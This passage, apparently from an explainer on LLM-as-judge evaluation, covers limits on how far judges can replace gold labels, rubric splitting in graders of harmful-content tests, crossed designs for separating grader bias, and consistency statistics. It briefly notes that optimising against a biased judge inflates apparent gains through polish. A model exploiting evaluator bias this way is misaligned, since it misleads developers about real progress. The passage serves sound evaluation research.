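Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's responses, and both are right at least half the time. In that case, correction can save at most half the gold labels.

For example, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of its answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, which the evaluator can identify only with gold labels. The squared correlation between the verdicts and the gold labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so the evaluator still needs 56 gold labels to match the precision of 100 without the judge.

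The general argument compares the judge's errors with the variation it has to explain. If a model is right with probability b, the variance of the gold labels is b(1 − b). Now turn each of the judge's verdicts into the best available estimate of the probability that the response is correct. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, the mean squared error of those estimates is at least (1 − b)/2. The share of the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least

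[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b),

which is at least one half because b can't exceed 1. Human labels have to account for the rest.

A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes a tenth as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 times the number of labels to 20 times. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to recognise a plain refusal. But the lower limit can apply to safety tests even when judging is fairly easy. If 99% of a model's responses are safe and the judge agrees with human reviewers on 95% of them, the judge errs more often than the model.

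High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that called every response safe would agree with the reviewers 99% of the time on that model, but its verdicts would carry no information.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was usually below a factor of two, and often well below. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

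### Separate calls and RAND's warning

Labels are expensive, so it makes sense to prevent shared error where possible. Grading each criterion in a separate call halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essays, but left Feuer and colleagues' ranking of models largely unchanged.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that dividing a rubric into parts can make grading less accurate. They tested five models as graders on HarmBench, a set of responses to harmful requests. Three people had marked each response as harmful or not, giving it a score from 0 to 3. With a single rubric, GPT-4.1 missed the human score by an average of 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 points. When the researchers divided the rubric into nine weighted subcriteria, the average error rose to 23.5%, or about 0.7 points. All five models did worse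 with the divided rubric, both on HarmBench and on student essays.

This conflicts less with the advice to separate criteria than it appears. Dev and colleagues split one overall grade into parts and then added them back together, whereas an evaluator who separates helpfulness from harmlessness wants two grades and doesn't need to add them. Some of the loss may also come from the weights, which the researchers had fitted to synthetic examples.

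Using a separate call for each checklist item had mixed results. On biology questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. On a DNA-ordering task, all five models did worse with separate calls. It is probably best to grade helpfulness and harmlessness in separate calls, use one simple rubric for each, and check both against human scores.

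### Crossed designs and held-out evaluators

To find out where a judge's errors come from, an evaluator can use a crossed design, in which several judges and people score the same responses from several models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework for analysing such data, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The framework predicts each score from an overall average, the grader's general leniency, the quality of the model and the difficulty of the question. Further terms account for graders who favour particular models or questions. AISI's software for fitting these statistical models is open source, and its *LLM judges on trial* explains the approach for a general audience.

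The framework can separate random disagreement from consistent bias. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggested that the graders hardly agreed. The fitted model showed that the people consistently gave higher scores than the judges. After Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's leniency from the predictions, agreement was much higher. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how common such biases are.

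The published framework has no term for the criterion being graded, so it must be extended to detect halo. An evaluator could collect both helpfulness and harmlessness grades from every grader, then add an effect for each grader's reaction to each response that is shared by the two grades. If a judge gives a polished response unexpectedly high grades for both, the effect would capture this. But the expected grades depend on the other graders, so a large group of judges with the same bias could make an unbiased human look like the outlier, as in Sunkavalli's essays.

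Developers can also keep one evaluator out of training and use it only to measure progress. In the earlier best-of-16 example, 0.63 points of the reported 1.74-point gain were real and 0.89 came from polish. A held-out judge whose bias toward polish correlated with the first judge's at 0.44 would measure a gain of 0.63 + 0.44 × 0.89, or 1.02 points.

A held-out evaluator helps in proportion to its independence. It becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use it to choose between training runs, because they then start selecting for its errors too.

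### Consistency statistics without gold labels

Checking only whether a judge is consistent, without comparing its verdicts to labels, can mislead, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts, nearly always because it credited an answer with a point that wasn't there.

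Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, which is high when answers that satisfy one point on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231), so it mostly reflected the answers rather than the judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

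Shared error can make a judge look more consistent. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it back to 0.52. A strong halo effect could also raise KR-20, because an error that affects every criterion looks like agreement between them.

Zhu tested only one judge, on answers to 13 questions, so the close match between the two figures is partly luck, but the argument doesn't depend on it. When one judge grades everything with one prompt, an evaluator can't tell from the data how much of the result comes from the judge and how much from the answers. The evaluator needs gold labels to measure the judge's accuracy, or several versions of the prompt to measure how much its verdicts depend on wording. Labels also show where to make repairs. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist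 points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so those five would be good ones to rewrite first.
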